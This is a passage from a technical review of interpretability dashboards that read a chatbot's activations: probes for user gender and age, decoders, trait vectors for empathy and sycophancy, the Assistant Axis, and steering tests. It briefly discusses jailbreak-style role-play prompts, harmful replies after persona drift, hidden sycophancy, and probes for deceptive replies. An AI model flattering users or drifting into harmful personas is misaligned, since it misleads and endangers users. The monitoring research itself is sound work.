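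Choi and colleagues distinguished the chatbot's belief about the user from the truth by inferring the belief from its later answers, as they did for nationality. They took PRISM conversations and had Llama 3.1 8B continue each one twice, once with a Wikipedia-style summary box about the user and once with the user's obituary. If both implied the same gender, they counted that as the model's belief, whether or not it was correct. Their own method for reading the activations matched the belief in 73% of these conversations and the user's true gender in 61%. It also matched the belief better than a linear probe trained on true genders did.

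Some of the errors that a comparison with real users reveals therefore come from the network itself. The evidence covers only one attribute and one small model. For other attributes and for the 70B version of Llama 3.1, Choi and colleagues could not find test questions that didn't push the model toward an answer.

### Decoders that answer questions about activations

Their method replaces the probe with a second language model, called a decoder, which takes in activations and answers questions about them in words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, puts methods that interpret activations directly in language in a separate family. The simplest, the logit lens, requires no training. A language model's final step turns its last activations into a prediction of the next word, and the logit lens applies this step to the activations of earlier layers.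 Used at the end of TalkTuner's appended sentence, the logit lens could show whether "male" or "female" was already the more likely next word halfway through the network.

Choi and colleagues' decoder starts as a copy of the model under study. The original model processes a conversation, and software records its activations for the user's message. The copy then receives a row of question marks, one for each recorded token, followed by a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" Software replaces the activations at the question marks with the recorded ones, and the copy generates an answer in words.

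Training uses 80 attributes, including how often someone exercises. In one example, the system prompt describes a person who exercises a few times each month, and the user asks, "How many calories should I be eating per day?" The decoder receives only the activations for the question and must predict how often the user exercises. This avoids much of Garg's objection, because the words of the question don't contain the answer. If the decoder succeeds, the network must have carried the information forward from the system prompt.

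A designer would need a new probe for every attribute, whereas a decoder can answer questions about attributes that weren't in its training data. When Choi and colleagues left out six attributes, including gender and marital status, during training, the decoder mostly did at least as well as asking the chatbot an open question about the user. Decoders also handled new kinds of conversation better than probes trained on the same synthetic data. This comparison isn't entirely fair, since each probe received only five tokens from one layer, while the decoder received the whole message.

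Asking the chatbot directly is an alternative to using a decoder, and it often worked well with the 8B model. That model identified the true gender of PRISM's users 56% of the time, not far behind the decoder's 61%. The 70B model gave the right gender 26% of the time when asked an open question and 6% when asked a multiple-choice question, while the decoder got 47%. Scores as low as 6% probably reflect a reluctance to guess a user's gender more than a lack of information, and the decoder's advantage here is that it gives an answer. But 47% is also poor, since Neplenbroek and colleagues put the score for always naming the most common gender in PRISM at about 50%, although on a slightly different selection of conversations.

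Decoders also need more compute than probes. In TalkTuner's setting, a probe needs 5,120 multiplications for each value it reads. A decoder runs a second language model, as large as the chatbot, for every question, and Choi and colleagues average over several wordings of each question to get a stable answer. The extra compute matters little to a researcher studying a stored conversation, but it would be substantial for a panel that shows a dozen attributes to every user.

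A further problem with using one language model to interpret another is that the descriptions may reflect the interpreter's own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines this problem. Suppose a user mentions a pension, and the chatbot's activations encode the word. The decoder has learned that pensioners tend to be old, so it could answer "older adult" even if the chatbot had made no such inference. Choi and colleagues reduce this risk by training their decoder only on cases where the chatbot's replies showed the attribute, but it could still make its own inference in a conversation where the replies don't show it.

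A sparse autoencoder does not need a second language model. It learns many directions without labels and describes each list of activations using only a few of them. Researchers then name a direction by reading the texts that activate it, so they may find attributes that nobody thought to look for. But they would still have to show that a direction for old age represents the user's age and not that of a grandmother the user mentioned.

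*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) combines a similar form of compression with a decoder. The encoder reduces the activations for each token to a small set of concepts, without access to the question being asked. The decoder answers the question using only those concepts. The researchers fine-tuned the system on Choi and colleagues' data about users. In principle, a developer who gets the answer "older adult" can check whether the encoder passed on a concept of old age or only one of pensions.

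## Reading the system model from activations

To get labelled examples of a chatbot's own traits, researchers can tell the chatbot to be warm or cold and record its activations while it replies. The two MIT interfaces turn these recordings into trait vectors, which are directions in activation space that separate replies showing a trait from replies showing its opposite. The panel's trait score measures how far the current activations lie along that direction.

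The approach goes back to *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which looked for directions that represent whole concepts, such as honesty or power-seeking, instead of starting from single neurons. In 2025, Anthropic's work on persona vectors extended it to personality traits. According to *The Assistant Axis*, that work also showed that training can shift a model's character along these directions, often in unexpected ways. Karny and colleagues adopted the method and added steps to make scores comparable across traits.

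### Building a trait vector

Both interfaces build their vectors in nearly the same way. For empathy, the steps are:

1. A version of Claude writes five pairs of contrasting system prompts. In one pair, the first prompt asks for compassion and genuine care, and the second asks for detachment and a focus on facts.
2. Claude also writes 40 questions that should bring out the difference, such as how to support a close friend who has just lost their job.
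3. Llama answers every question under each of the ten prompts. This produces 400 replies, and software records the activations at every layer.
4. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, rates from 0 to 100 how much empathy each reply shows. The researchers keep replies to the compassionate prompts if they score above 50 and replies to the detached prompts if they score below 50.
5. Software averages the activations over the tokens of each reply, and then over all the kept replies on each side. The trait vector is the compassionate average minus the detached average.

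Suppose a network had only two activations per token, and the averages were (5, 1) for the compassionate replies and (3, 1) for the detached ones. The empathy vector would be (5, 1) − (3, 1) = (2, 0).

The 2025 interface covers eight traits of Llama-3.2-3B: empathy, sociality, encouragement, funniness, formality, sycophancy, hallucination and toxicity. The 2026 interface uses the larger Llama-3.1-8B and covers empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, sophistication and roboticness. Karny and colleagues rejected the 3B model for the 2026 interface because its behavior in conversation was too inconsistent to analyze reliably, which is a reason to be more cautious about the 2025 scores.

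A trait vector needs far less data than a probe and no training, but the subtraction keeps everything that differs between the two groups of replies. If the compassionate replies are also longer or contain more questions, the vector will partly point toward length and questions. The judge can't prevent this, because it only checks for empathy. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that probes or other methods might capture the traits more faithfully and recommend a systematic comparison.

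The judge also limits what the vectors can be expected to detect, because it reads only text. The sycophancy vector, for example, comes from replies in which the sycophancy was visible. Detecting hidden sycophancy is one reason to read activations, and the vector might respond to it, but testing whether it does would require examples of hidden sycophancy.

### From the vector to a score

The 2025 paper gives the score as

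s = a·v / ‖v‖,

and the 2026 paper gives it as

s = a·v / ‖v‖².

Here, a is the list of current activations, v is the trait vector, a·v is the same sum of products that a probe computes, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. For example, if a = (3, 4) and v = (2, 0), then a·v is 3 × 2 + 4 × 0 = 6 and ‖v‖ is 2. The first formula gives 6/2 = 3 and the second gives 6/4 = 1.5.

The first formula gives the distance of the point (3, 4) along the empathy direction, which is 3 units. The second divides that distance by the length of the trait vector v. Since v runs from the average detached reply to the average compassionate one, a rise of 1 in the second score equals the whole gap between them. This helps when traits have vectors of different lengths. If v were (4, 0), the first formula would still give 3, but the second would give 0.75, because the same distance would cover a smaller share of the gap.

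The two interfaces may have used the same score. After giving its formula, the 2025 paper adds that the researchers normalized the score by the magnitude of the trait vector. If this was in addition to the division already in the formula, the result is the 2026 formula.

The two interfaces read the activations at different points. The 2025 version reads them at the last token of the system prompt, while the 2026 version reads them at the last token of the user's newest message, which lets the panel update before the reply appears. In both versions the score is a forecast, although it's easy to mistake for a measurement of what the chatbot has just written.

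Which token the dashboard reads could matter a great deal. Chat software inserts formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply. Karny and colleagues describe their token both as the last one of the user's prompt and as the one immediately before the response, and these are the same token only if the "prompt" includes the formatting. In Claude, emotion readings at the end of the user's message can be almost unrelated to those just before the reply. If Llama works similarly and the dashboard reads the last word the user typed, an angry message could raise the chatbot's toxicity score even if the chatbot is about to answer politely.

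### Rescaling and opposite labels

Raw scores have different ranges for different traits, so a score of 0.5 might indicate a lot of toxicity but only a little empathy. Karny and colleagues therefore look for each trait's extremes. In 2025 they had Claude write 50 system prompts per trait, half expressing the trait as strongly as possible and half expressing its opposite. In 2026 they used one prompt for each extreme and simulated 12-turn conversations, with user messages written to push each trait up or down. They repeated these conversations with the messages in ten random orders and took the highest and lowest scores from any turn.

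The software then divides positive scores by the highest score and negative scores by the lowest. The 2026 version also caps the result at 1. Each trait has two opposite labels on the panel, and only one can be above zero at a time. If the highest and lowest empathy scores are 3 and −0.5, a raw score of 1.5 becomes "empathetic, 50%" and "unempathetic, 0%". A raw score of −0.25 becomes "unempathetic, 50%", although it is only a sixth as far from zero.

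Each percentage compares a score with the highest one in a set of synthetic tests. "Empathetic, 50%" means that the score is half as high as that maximum, not that the chatbot has an even chance of being empathetic or that half of its replies will be. A different set of tests could have given a different percentage.

Switching labels at zero is also correct only if zero is neutral, which the formulas don't guarantee. In the toy example, the activations (3, 4) have the same first number as the average detached reply, (3, 1), and the second number doesn't affect the score because the vector is (2, 0). So the chatbot is as empathetic as the average detached reply, yet the panel shows "empathetic, 50%". The midpoint between the compassionate and detached averages is (4, 1), which scores 2. Subtracting 2 would change the score from 1.5 to −0.5 and the label to "unempathetic". Neither published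 formula includes this correction.

Some results would be hard to interpret if a score of zero were not the true neutral point. In one conversation from the 2026 study, a participant asked for advice on making friends and found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic", but its empathy score was negative at every turn. Karny and colleagues treat this as the participant's error. The score could also be wrong, since a warm reply would get a negative score if the true neutral point were well below zero.

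The labels can also mislead because the panel's opposite of "sycophantic" is "honest", and in 2025 the opposite of "hallucinatory" was "truthful". A chatbot that never flatters anyone can still make false statements. A score of "honest, 74%" only places the chatbot between replies to prompts that asked for sycophancy and replies to prompts that asked for the opposite, but a user may take it as a reason to believe the answer.

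### What the validation tested

To check the scores, Karny and colleagues had Claude write system prompts that express a trait at a given level, such as empathy at 3 out of 10. They fitted a straight line relating the resulting scores to the requested levels. R² is the share of the variation in the scores that the line explains, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

In 2025, Karny and colleagues used 25 prompts per trait, five at each of five levels. R² was between 0.73 and 0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, about 0.56 for sycophancy and encouragement, and only 0.34 for hallucination. The researchers suggest that hallucination is hard to produce on demand and that Llama's refusals left fewer usable examples of the safety-related traits. A more basic problem may be that the network represents following a system prompt's instruction to make up facts quite differently from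 hallucinating in ordinary use, when the chatbot is supposed to answer correctly.

The 2026 test was larger, with ten levels, 100 prompts per trait and 20 questions per prompt. R² was at least 0.90 for all six traits, but only after Karny and colleagues rebuilt the toxicity and sycophancy vectors. The first versions had validated poorly, partly because Llama refused some requests and partly because the judge misclassified replies. For the second versions, the researchers generated five replies instead of one for each prompt-question pair and replaced the judge with the stronger GPT-4.1.

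Several choices probably make the 2026 figures look better than they would on new material. Half of the 20 questions came from the set used to build the vectors. The researchers also chose to read the layer with the highest R² on the same data, and the same Claude model wrote the prompts for both building and testing the vectors.

Three people, one of them an author, checked whether Claude's prompts expressed the intended levels. They rated 60 of the prompts without knowing the levels and were off by about one point out of ten on average. This is decent agreement, but it doesn't show that Llama's replies had the intended level of the trait.

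An R² of 0.90 therefore means that the score rises with how strongly a system prompt asks for the trait, as any useful score must. But a prompt that asks for a lot of empathy uses different words from one that asks for a little, so the trait scores need the same comparison with word counts that Garg made for TalkTuner's probes.

The test also did not measure whether the scores predict harm, such as whether chatbots with high sycophancy scores endorse more false claims or whether those with high toxicity scores insult more people. A designer would need such evidence before marking part of the scale in red as dangerous.

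### What moves the scores, and what barely does

In the 2025 work, shorter system prompts got more extreme scores than longer ones with an equivalent meaning. The scores were reliable only when prompts consisted of complete, properly punctuated sentences. Karny and colleagues suspect that averaging over more tokens adds noise, but their formula uses only the last token of the prompt, so the cause remains unclear.

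In 2026 they limited the system prompts they generated to three sentences. The 2026 scores also depend on the user's messages, and no one can limit those in the same way. If the length effect also applies to messages, a score could jump because the user typed "ok thanks" after several long paragraphs. A designer could check this by sending short and long versions of the same message and comparing the scores.

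Karny and colleagues also tested how much a single user message changes the scores. For each trait, Claude wrote some messages meant to make the chatbot show more of the trait and others meant to make it show its opposite. The table gives the average change in score for a chatbot with an ordinary assistant prompt.

| Trait | Message meant to raise it | Message meant to lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | +0.66 | −0.12 |
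| Roboticness | +0.46 | −0.45 |
| Sophistication | +0.39 | −0.22 |
| Romanticness | +0.37 | −0.01 |
| Toxicity | +0.24 | −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | +0.06 | −0.23 |

All twelve changes are in the intended direction, which Karny and colleagues take to confirm that the scores respond to the conversation. But two are close to zero. The −0.01 for romanticness is easy to explain, because an ordinary assistant is already platonic and can hardly become more so. The +0.06 for sycophancy is more worrying. The messages may have failed to make Llama sycophantic, in which case the score should have barely changed, or Llama may have flattered the user without the score reflecting it. Researchers would have to rate Llama's replies to tell which happened.

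Until someone does, a steady sycophancy score is weak evidence that the chatbot isn't being sycophantic. Under a second system prompt, with instructions to be bold and willing to role-play, the same kind of message raised the score by 0.14, still far less than the 0.69 for empathy.

### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* applies a similar method to the broader question of how far the model has moved from its usual Assistant character. The researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each play 275 roles, such as editor, jester, oracle and ghost. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, giving 1,200 replies. A judge removed the replies in which the model didn't take on the role, and the researchers averaged the activations from the rest to get a vector for that role.

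They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The main direction had fantastical characters such as bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default Assistant was very close to the consultants' end. The roles fell in nearly the same order along this direction in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

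The Assistant Axis is the average activations of the default Assistant minus the average of the role vectors. Steering a model along this axis changes how readily it takes on other identities. The researchers gave Qwen a system prompt that made it an economist. When a user asked where it came from, it answered that Alibaba had developed it. After the researchers steered it away from the Assistant end of the axis, it answered that it was born in São Paulo.

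The axis has been tested against harmful replies, while the MIT trait scores have not. The researchers opened each conversation by giving Qwen or one of the other models one of the 275 roles and an unrelated question. They recorded the model's position on the axis, then asked a harmful question, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. They used 2,750 openings and 440 harmful questions. The farther a model was from the Assistant end after the opening, the more often it gave a harmful answer, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52.

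Correlations of this size leave most of the variation unexplained. For example, the angel and demon personas are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Readings near the Assistant end are more informative, because harmful answers were very rare there. A dashboard could treat a reading near that end as fairly reassuring, and one far from it as a reason to look more closely at what the chatbot is doing.

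The researchers also followed the axis through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the Assistant end when helping with code or writing, and moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about the nature of AI. Their position depended mostly on the user's latest message rather than on gradual drift over many turns. Its content accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply moved from the previous one. A chatbot may therefore stay away from the Assistant end mainly because the user keeps sending emotional messages. If so, a practical question might bring it back quickly.

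The axis can also be used to control the model. In activation capping, software checks the model's position on the axis at several layers and, if it is below a threshold, raises it to that threshold. With the best settings, capping reduced harmful replies to role-play prompts designed to defeat the model's safeguards by nearly 60% according to the paper, or roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary, without lowering performance on four capability benchmarks.

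Anthropic's demonstration with Neuronpedia lets visitors chat with an ordinary and a capped version of Llama 3.3 70B while watching a scale from "Role-Play" to "Assistant". The prepared examples include a conversation about isolation and one about tax fraud. By comparing the two versions, visitors can see how the replies change along the scale, which scores alone can't show.

Karny and colleagues object that a single axis doesn't let users judge a chatbot on the various traits that matter to them. The objection is fair, because someone who sees the marker move toward "Role-Play" doesn't know whether the chatbot has become romantic, hostile or merely poetic. Their own panel names the trait, but there is less evidence that the name is right. Used together, the axis could show that the chatbot has left its usual character, and the trait scores could suggest how.

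### Emotion directions in Claude

The MIT interfaces use small open models, but Sofroniew and colleagues applied a related method to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model at the time. For each of the 171 emotions, Claude wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who feels it. The researchers averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onward, when the emotion should be apparent, and subtracted the average over all emotions. "Sad" therefore means sadder than the average emotional story, and the method doesn't need an opposite such as "happy" for comparison.

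They found that things unrelated to emotion could also affect the readings. To reduce this, they recorded Claude's activations on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the main directions in which these varied, and removed those directions from the emotion vectors. Their main findings were the same without this step. A similar step might still be worth trying on the trait vectors, where prompt length is known to have an effect. It would remove the directions that separate short prompts from long ones with the same meaning.

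Their validation was also harder to pass by responding to wording alone, because they wrote 12 user messages that suggest an emotion without naming it. One message, from a person who has been unemployed for 18 months and has just received an eviction notice, should activate the "desperate" direction. The matching directions responded strongly just before Claude's reply. A comparable test for sycophancy would use messages from people who are wrong and hope for agreement, with no instruction to flatter them.

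All 12 messages also activated the "loving" direction, which Sofroniew and colleagues link to Claude's tendency to reply with empathy. So the activations just before the reply to the person facing eviction combine the user's desperation with the warmth of the coming answer, and the dashboard's software would again have to separate the two.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) notes that the directions for the present speaker overlap with those from third-person stories. The MIT vectors also come from a kind of fiction, since Llama was acting out an instruction to be warm or cold. "Empathetic" on the panel may therefore describe a role.

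### Interfaces that don't start from a list of traits

In all of these methods, researchers first choose a trait, a role or an emotion and then look for its direction. An interface can also start from whatever features the network contains. *Understanding and steering Llama 3* (McGrath, 2024) introduced a desktop interface from the interpretability company Goodfire that did this for Llama-3-8B. Its features came from a sparse autoencoder, and users could inspect and change them. Goodfire has since retired the interface, according to a February 2026 note on the company's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*.

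Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, built Monitor, an interface that works with individual neurons. Steinhardt explains in *Scalably Understanding AI with AI* that language models with 8 billion parameters generate a description of what activates each neuron, and that these descriptions are about as good as human-written ones or slightly better. Researchers used Monitor to investigate why language models often rank 9.8 below 9.11.

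In an example from a comment on Transluce's founding letter, a user asked Llama how many r's are in "berry", and it answered zero. The Monitor interface showed a group of active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the user suppressed those neurons, Llama gave the correct answer, two. No one would have put "thinking about rupees" on a fixed list of traits. But to find the cause, the user had to already know the answer was wrong and be willing to search through groups of neurons, which is a lot to expect of someone in the middle of a conversation.

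An open-ended interface can still leave out some features. For safety, Goodfire removed about 30% of the features it had found in Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5% of those in Llama 3.3 70B. These figures include "dead" features, which have no use, but many of the others concerned graphic descriptions of criminal content. Hiding those makes sense if users can turn features up, but on a dashboard that only displays readings, they might provide some of the most useful warnings.

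Goodfire also found that the autoencoders that work best for steering are narrower and sparser than usual, and expects this to make them worse at classifying text. A dashboard that both shows a trait and lets the user change it may therefore need one direction for the display and another for the control. TalkTuner already uses separate probes for reading and steering. The slider and the reading may share a label even though they use different directions in the network.

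## Whether a reading reflects what drives the answer

In TalkTuner's user study, a man asked the chatbot what to wear and said nothing explicit about his gender. The panel read him as female, and the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. Whether the reading was right depends on which of three questions one asks:

- Is the reading true of the user? No, because he is a man.
- Is it true of the network? Probably, because a chatbot that represents its user as a woman would tend to suggest dresses.
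- Does the network use what the probe reads? The dresses suggest so but don't settle it, since something in his messages could have produced both the reading and the dresses separately.

In several cases Chen and colleagues saw, the panel was wrong about a participant but matched the chatbot's behavior. These may be the most useful readings a dashboard can give, because a man who is offered dresses can see why and what to correct. But the match is weaker evidence than it seems that the reading reflects what drives the answer. TalkTuner's probe reads the whole conversation, including the chatbot's earlier replies, so once the chatbot has suggested a dress, the word "dress" could push the next reading toward "female". A match is stronger evidence if the reading appears before the reply.

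### Information the network holds but doesn't use

Training adjusts a probe's weights to predict the label, whether or not the network's later layers use the direction those weights define. Suppose a network has two activations per token. Its later layers use only the first to set how simply the chatbot writes, and the second records whether the conversation mentions homework. If most of the children in the training conversations mention homework, a probe for "child" can be very accurate with the weights (0, 1), which ignore the first activation.

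For the activations (1.85, 1.00), this probe gives σ(1.00), or 73%. Steering with 2 × (0, 1) raises the second activation to 3.00 and the reading to 95%, but the chatbot's writing doesn't become any simpler. A teacher who mentions homework would also get a reading of "child", but the replies would be written for an adult.

A reading can correlate with the replies without influencing them. Neplenbroek and colleagues added questions, such as what salary to ask for, to tens of thousands of real conversations. They found that a conversation's topic generally predicted the advice better than the other features they examined. The models recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about job searches. Younger users talk about job searches more often, so a reading of "young" could correlate with lower salary recommendations even if the network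 didn't use age.

The effect of demographic groups was small by comparison. When two users discussed the same topic and belonged to the same group, Gemma's salary recommendations for them differed by $1,483 on average. The difference was $1,508 if only the group changed, and $1,677 if only the topic changed.

But these comparisons use people's true demographics, which the networks inferred poorly. If a chatbot mistakes a 50-year-old for a student and bases its advice on that, the analysis won't count this as an effect of age. The results show that users' real attributes have little influence on this advice, but the attributes the network assigns to them could have more.

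TalkTuner's reading probes are applied after a sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is" has been appended to the conversation. That sentence may prompt an estimate that the network would not otherwise have made, for instance when the user only asks how to boil an egg. The chatbot writes its reply without the appended sentence, so nothing the network computes at those extra tokens can affect the reply. At best, the reading reflects information that the tokens of the conversation also carry.

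Chen and colleagues compared the reading probe with a probe that reads the end of the user's message, without the appended sentence, on comments by 3,044 Reddit users of known gender. The reading probe's accuracy, averaged across men and women, was 85%, and the other probe's was 70%. On synthetic conversations, the two had been much closer, at 94% and 91%.

The appended sentence may have prompted an inference that was otherwise weak or absent. Chen and colleagues suggest instead that the sentence turns every conversation into the same familiar task, whereas the other probe had never been trained on requests like these. Training a new probe on the Reddit messages without the sentence would help distinguish these explanations. If that probe still did much worse, the sentence would probably be prompting or strengthening the inference.

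### The steering test

Chen and colleagues tested whether the network uses these directions by steering it. They trained control probes on the last token of the user's latest message, whose activations feed into the reply. For each attribute, they also wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as "How should I style my hair for a formal event?"

The researchers had LLaMa2Chat answer every question twice, pushing its representation of the user toward opposite values, such as female and male or adolescent and older adult. To do this, they added N·v, a vector v multiplied by N = 8, to the activations in layers 20 to 29, and repeated the change until the reply was complete. GPT-4 then judged which reply better suited, for example, a female user. The researchers repeated the test with the reading probes' weights as v, moving the activations by the same distance.

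| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering success, control probes | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |
| Steering success, reading probes | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Reading accuracy, control probes | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Reading accuracy, reading probes | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |

The control probes succeeded on 117 of the 120 questions and the reading probes on 105. GPT-4 would have been right half the time by guessing, so both sets of directions clearly affect the replies. The control probes did better even though the reading probes were slightly more accurate at reading every attribute.

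Some of the changes were stylistic. When asked to explain how genetic information flows from DNA to proteins, the chatbot gave a technical account to a user it represented as college-educated. For a user it represented as having some schooling, it compared the process to a game of telephone and added emojis. The change in the answer about flights to Hawaii was more serious. The question stated that the traveler lived in Los Angeles, so steering changed a factual claim that the traveler might rely on.

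As Chen and colleagues steered harder toward high socioeconomic status, the chatbot recommended more expensive cars and New York apartments. This makes it unlikely that the added vector was only disrupting the network.

The test is still easy. The researchers chose questions that should depend on the attribute, and compared replies at two opposite settings. GPT-4 could pick the right reply based only on an emoji or a formal greeting, even if the advice was the same. More importantly, adding a large vector shows that later layers can respond to a direction, but not that they respond to the smaller differences that arise in ordinary conversations.

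Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, studied differences that come from the conversation itself. They had GPT-4o write matched dialogues on the same topics, with or without hints of the user's race, gender or age, such as a mention of a Kwanzaa celebration. No dialogue stated the user's group. Each ended with a request for five film recommendations. The researchers gave the dialogues to five open models and measured how much the hints changed the models' activations and recommendations.

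Changes in the activations often correlated with changes in the recommendations, with correlations as high as 0.87. For hints that the user was Black, larger changes in the activations came with larger shifts in the recommendations in all five models. For hints that the user was white, the correlations were weak and no model's recommendations shifted significantly. One would expect this pattern if the hints affected the recommendations through the activations, but correlation alone can't establish that they did.

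Yan and colleagues therefore also removed the direction from three of the models while they were answering. If h is the list of activations and v is a direction of length 1, the operation is

h′ = h − α(v·h)v.

Setting α = 1 deletes the part of h that lies along v. For example, if h = (1.85, 1.00) and v = (1, 0), the result is (0, 1.00). This deletion tests whether the answer depended on that direction, whereas adding a vector tests whether the direction can change the answer.

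In Qwen3-8B, suppressing the race direction v lowered the share of race-associated films by up to 0.128, or about 0.6 of a film in a list of five. Suppressing a random direction changed the share by only 0.001. But the largest reduction came at α = 5, which multiplies the component along v by −4 rather than removing it, so some of the effect may come from pushing the model in the opposite direction.

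The direction also needs an accurate label. Yan and colleagues don't claim that the models first infer the user's race, since a mention of Kwanzaa could lead directly to films on related subjects. A panel could reasonably show that cultural references in the conversation are affecting the recommendations, but this experiment doesn't support the stronger claim "User: Black".

### Panels that both display and edit

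Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for why the reading probes steer less well than the control probes. The control probes were trained on activations recorded at the end of many different kinds of request, while the reading probes were trained only on the task of naming an attribute. The reading direction may also push activations to values that don't occur in real conversations, because the direction that best separates two clusters of points doesn't necessarily run from the center of one to the center of the other.

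Chen and colleagues used each probe to steer the chatbot's answer to a question about cars toward high socioeconomic status. With the reading probe, the chatbot recommended luxury brands but kept its usual greeting. With the control probe, it recommended luxury brands and also opened with "Good day to you, sir/madam".

Holmov and colleagues found a larger gap between reading and steering. Their method compresses the activations into a summary of 128 numbers and adds it to a second copy of the model, which isn't given the conversation. Training adjusts both steps until the copy gives the same multiple-choice answers about the user as the original. Probes could read the user's attributes almost as well from the summary as from the full activations.

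In Llama-3.1-8B, steering through the summary changed 78% of the model's answers about the user, compared with 21% for steering the full activations and 13% for a random direction. The comparison favors the summary, because Holmov and colleagues trained it on the same kind of question they used in the test. Even so, two representations that were almost equally easy to read gave very different amounts of control.

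On a panel with controls, a successful edit doesn't validate the reading. When a TalkTuner user pins gender to "male", the panel shows 100% because the user set it, and the software steers with the control probe. If the next reply is better, the control has worked, but the user has learned little about whether the earlier reading of "female" reflected what drove the earlier reply. The reading probes' own success at steering, which was 80% for gender, is better evidence for the reading.

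A designer could show the setting and the reading separately, as "set to male" and "currently reads female", and take a new reading while the steering is on. If the replies changed but the reading stayed at "female", the probe would be tracking something other than what changed the replies.

A control for turning an attribute off is harder to build than one for correcting it. *Reading Between the Prompts* tried both, steering with the weights of its probes. Steering toward the group that a user had explicitly named worked well, even when the rest of the conversation contained many stereotypes about another group. For users who hadn't named a group, the researchers steered toward the probes' "no information" class, and the models' answers generally mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. This is a reason to distrust a button labelled "don't guess my gender", since the panel could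 show "unknown" while the stereotypes in the replies got worse.

TalkTuner's controls also rely on the assumption that the network represents each attribute independently, so that changing gender does not change age or income. Chen and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation, and later results suggest it is often false. When Holmov and colleagues steered one attribute in Llama-3.1-8B, the model's answers about the other twelve also changed in 37% of cases on average.

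Yan and colleagues found that whether suppressing one attribute also affects another depends on the model and the attributes. Suppressing the gender direction in Mistral lowered the share of gender-stereotyped films by 0.169 and barely affected the share associated with race. In Qwen3-8B, when the dialogues contained hints of both race and age, the shares associated with each fell together, by 0.130 and 0.104. Someone who corrects "female" to "male" might therefore also change the age or income that the chatbot assumes. A panel could catch some of these side effects by rereading every attribute after an edit.

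### Asking the chatbot or classifying the transcript

The software could fill a panel more easily by asking the chatbot what it thinks about the user, or by running a separate classifier on the text of the conversation. Neither method needs access to activations, so both would work with commercial chatbots that return only text.

Asking worked badly with LLaMa2Chat. It declined to guess the user's gender in 88% of the synthetic conversations and their socioeconomic status in 37%. Chen and colleagues tried several ways around this:

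| Method | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question from the user | 48% | 10% | 60% | 41% |
| Question in a system message | 49% | 69% | 60% | 58% |
| Reply forced to begin "I think the … of this user is" | 60% | 86% | 45% | 77% |
| Reading probe | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |

The last two methods use nearly the same sentence, but one takes the chatbot's next word and the other takes its activations. In one example, Chen and colleagues used the logit lens to see which word each layer favored. The middle layers favored the correct gender but the last two layers overrode it, so the network had evidently computed an answer that it didn't output.

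The comparison between using the probes and asking the chatbot is uneven, because the probes were trained on thousands of labelled conversations of the same kind and the chatbot had no such examples. Garg's word counts also did about as well as the probes without access to the network. The probes' advantage over asking on these conversations therefore isn't an argument for reading activations in particular.

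*Reading Between the Prompts* provides a better test. The researchers trained probes only on introductions that either stated the user's group ("Hello I am a 16-year-old") or gave no information. They then tested the probes on conversations in which the user named no group but mentioned stereotyped foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The training data contained no stereotypes, so the probes couldn't have learned from it to connect miso soup with Asian users.

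After conversations with stereotypically Asian content, the probe for Gemma 2 9B predicted "Asian" 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and 0%. When the user asked, "What is my race?", no model named the stereotyped group more than 2% of the time.

The probes might be responding to Asian food as a topic, even if the network hasn't assigned a race to the user. But some of the replies support the reading that it had. When the user asked for a story about attending a festival from their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. These effects were significant only for some groups and models. Where they occur, a panel that relied on asking the chatbot would be falsely reassuring, because it would show "race: unknown" beside a story based on an assumed race.

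Most of the evidence on transcript classifiers comes from safety monitoring, where developers want to flag risky conversations automatically. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained probes on synthetic data and tested them on real-world datasets. On average, the probes scored a high-stakes conversation above an ordinary one more than 91% of the time. Medium-sized language models that read the text did about as well but used far more compute. The paper leaves open whether any safety-critical states show up only in activations.

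In its summary of earlier work, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes often detect high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent earlier and more efficiently than text classifiers. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes the results of direct comparisons as mixed. Probes matched or beat text monitors on many tasks, including detecting dishonest replies to unsafe requests, but access to the network's internals didn't improve an automated auditing agent's performance.

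These studies compare how well different methods detect a fact about the conversation, such as whether the stakes are high. But a dashboard has to show the chatbot's assumptions, even when they are wrong. A good transcript classifier might have correctly labelled the man in TalkTuner's study "male" or "unknown". That label would have been more accurate than the probe's, but it would not have explained why the chatbot suggested dresses.

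A fair comparison for dashboards would test which reading better predicts how the chatbot will treat the user. Choi and colleagues came close when they scored their decoder against both the user's true gender and the gender implied by the model's later text. A panel could also use both methods. If the transcript gives no clue to the user's gender but the probe reads "female, 85%", the disagreement would suggest that either the chatbot has made an unfounded assumption or the probe is wrong, and the user could look at the replies to check which.

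### Users who exploit the readings and systems that mislead them

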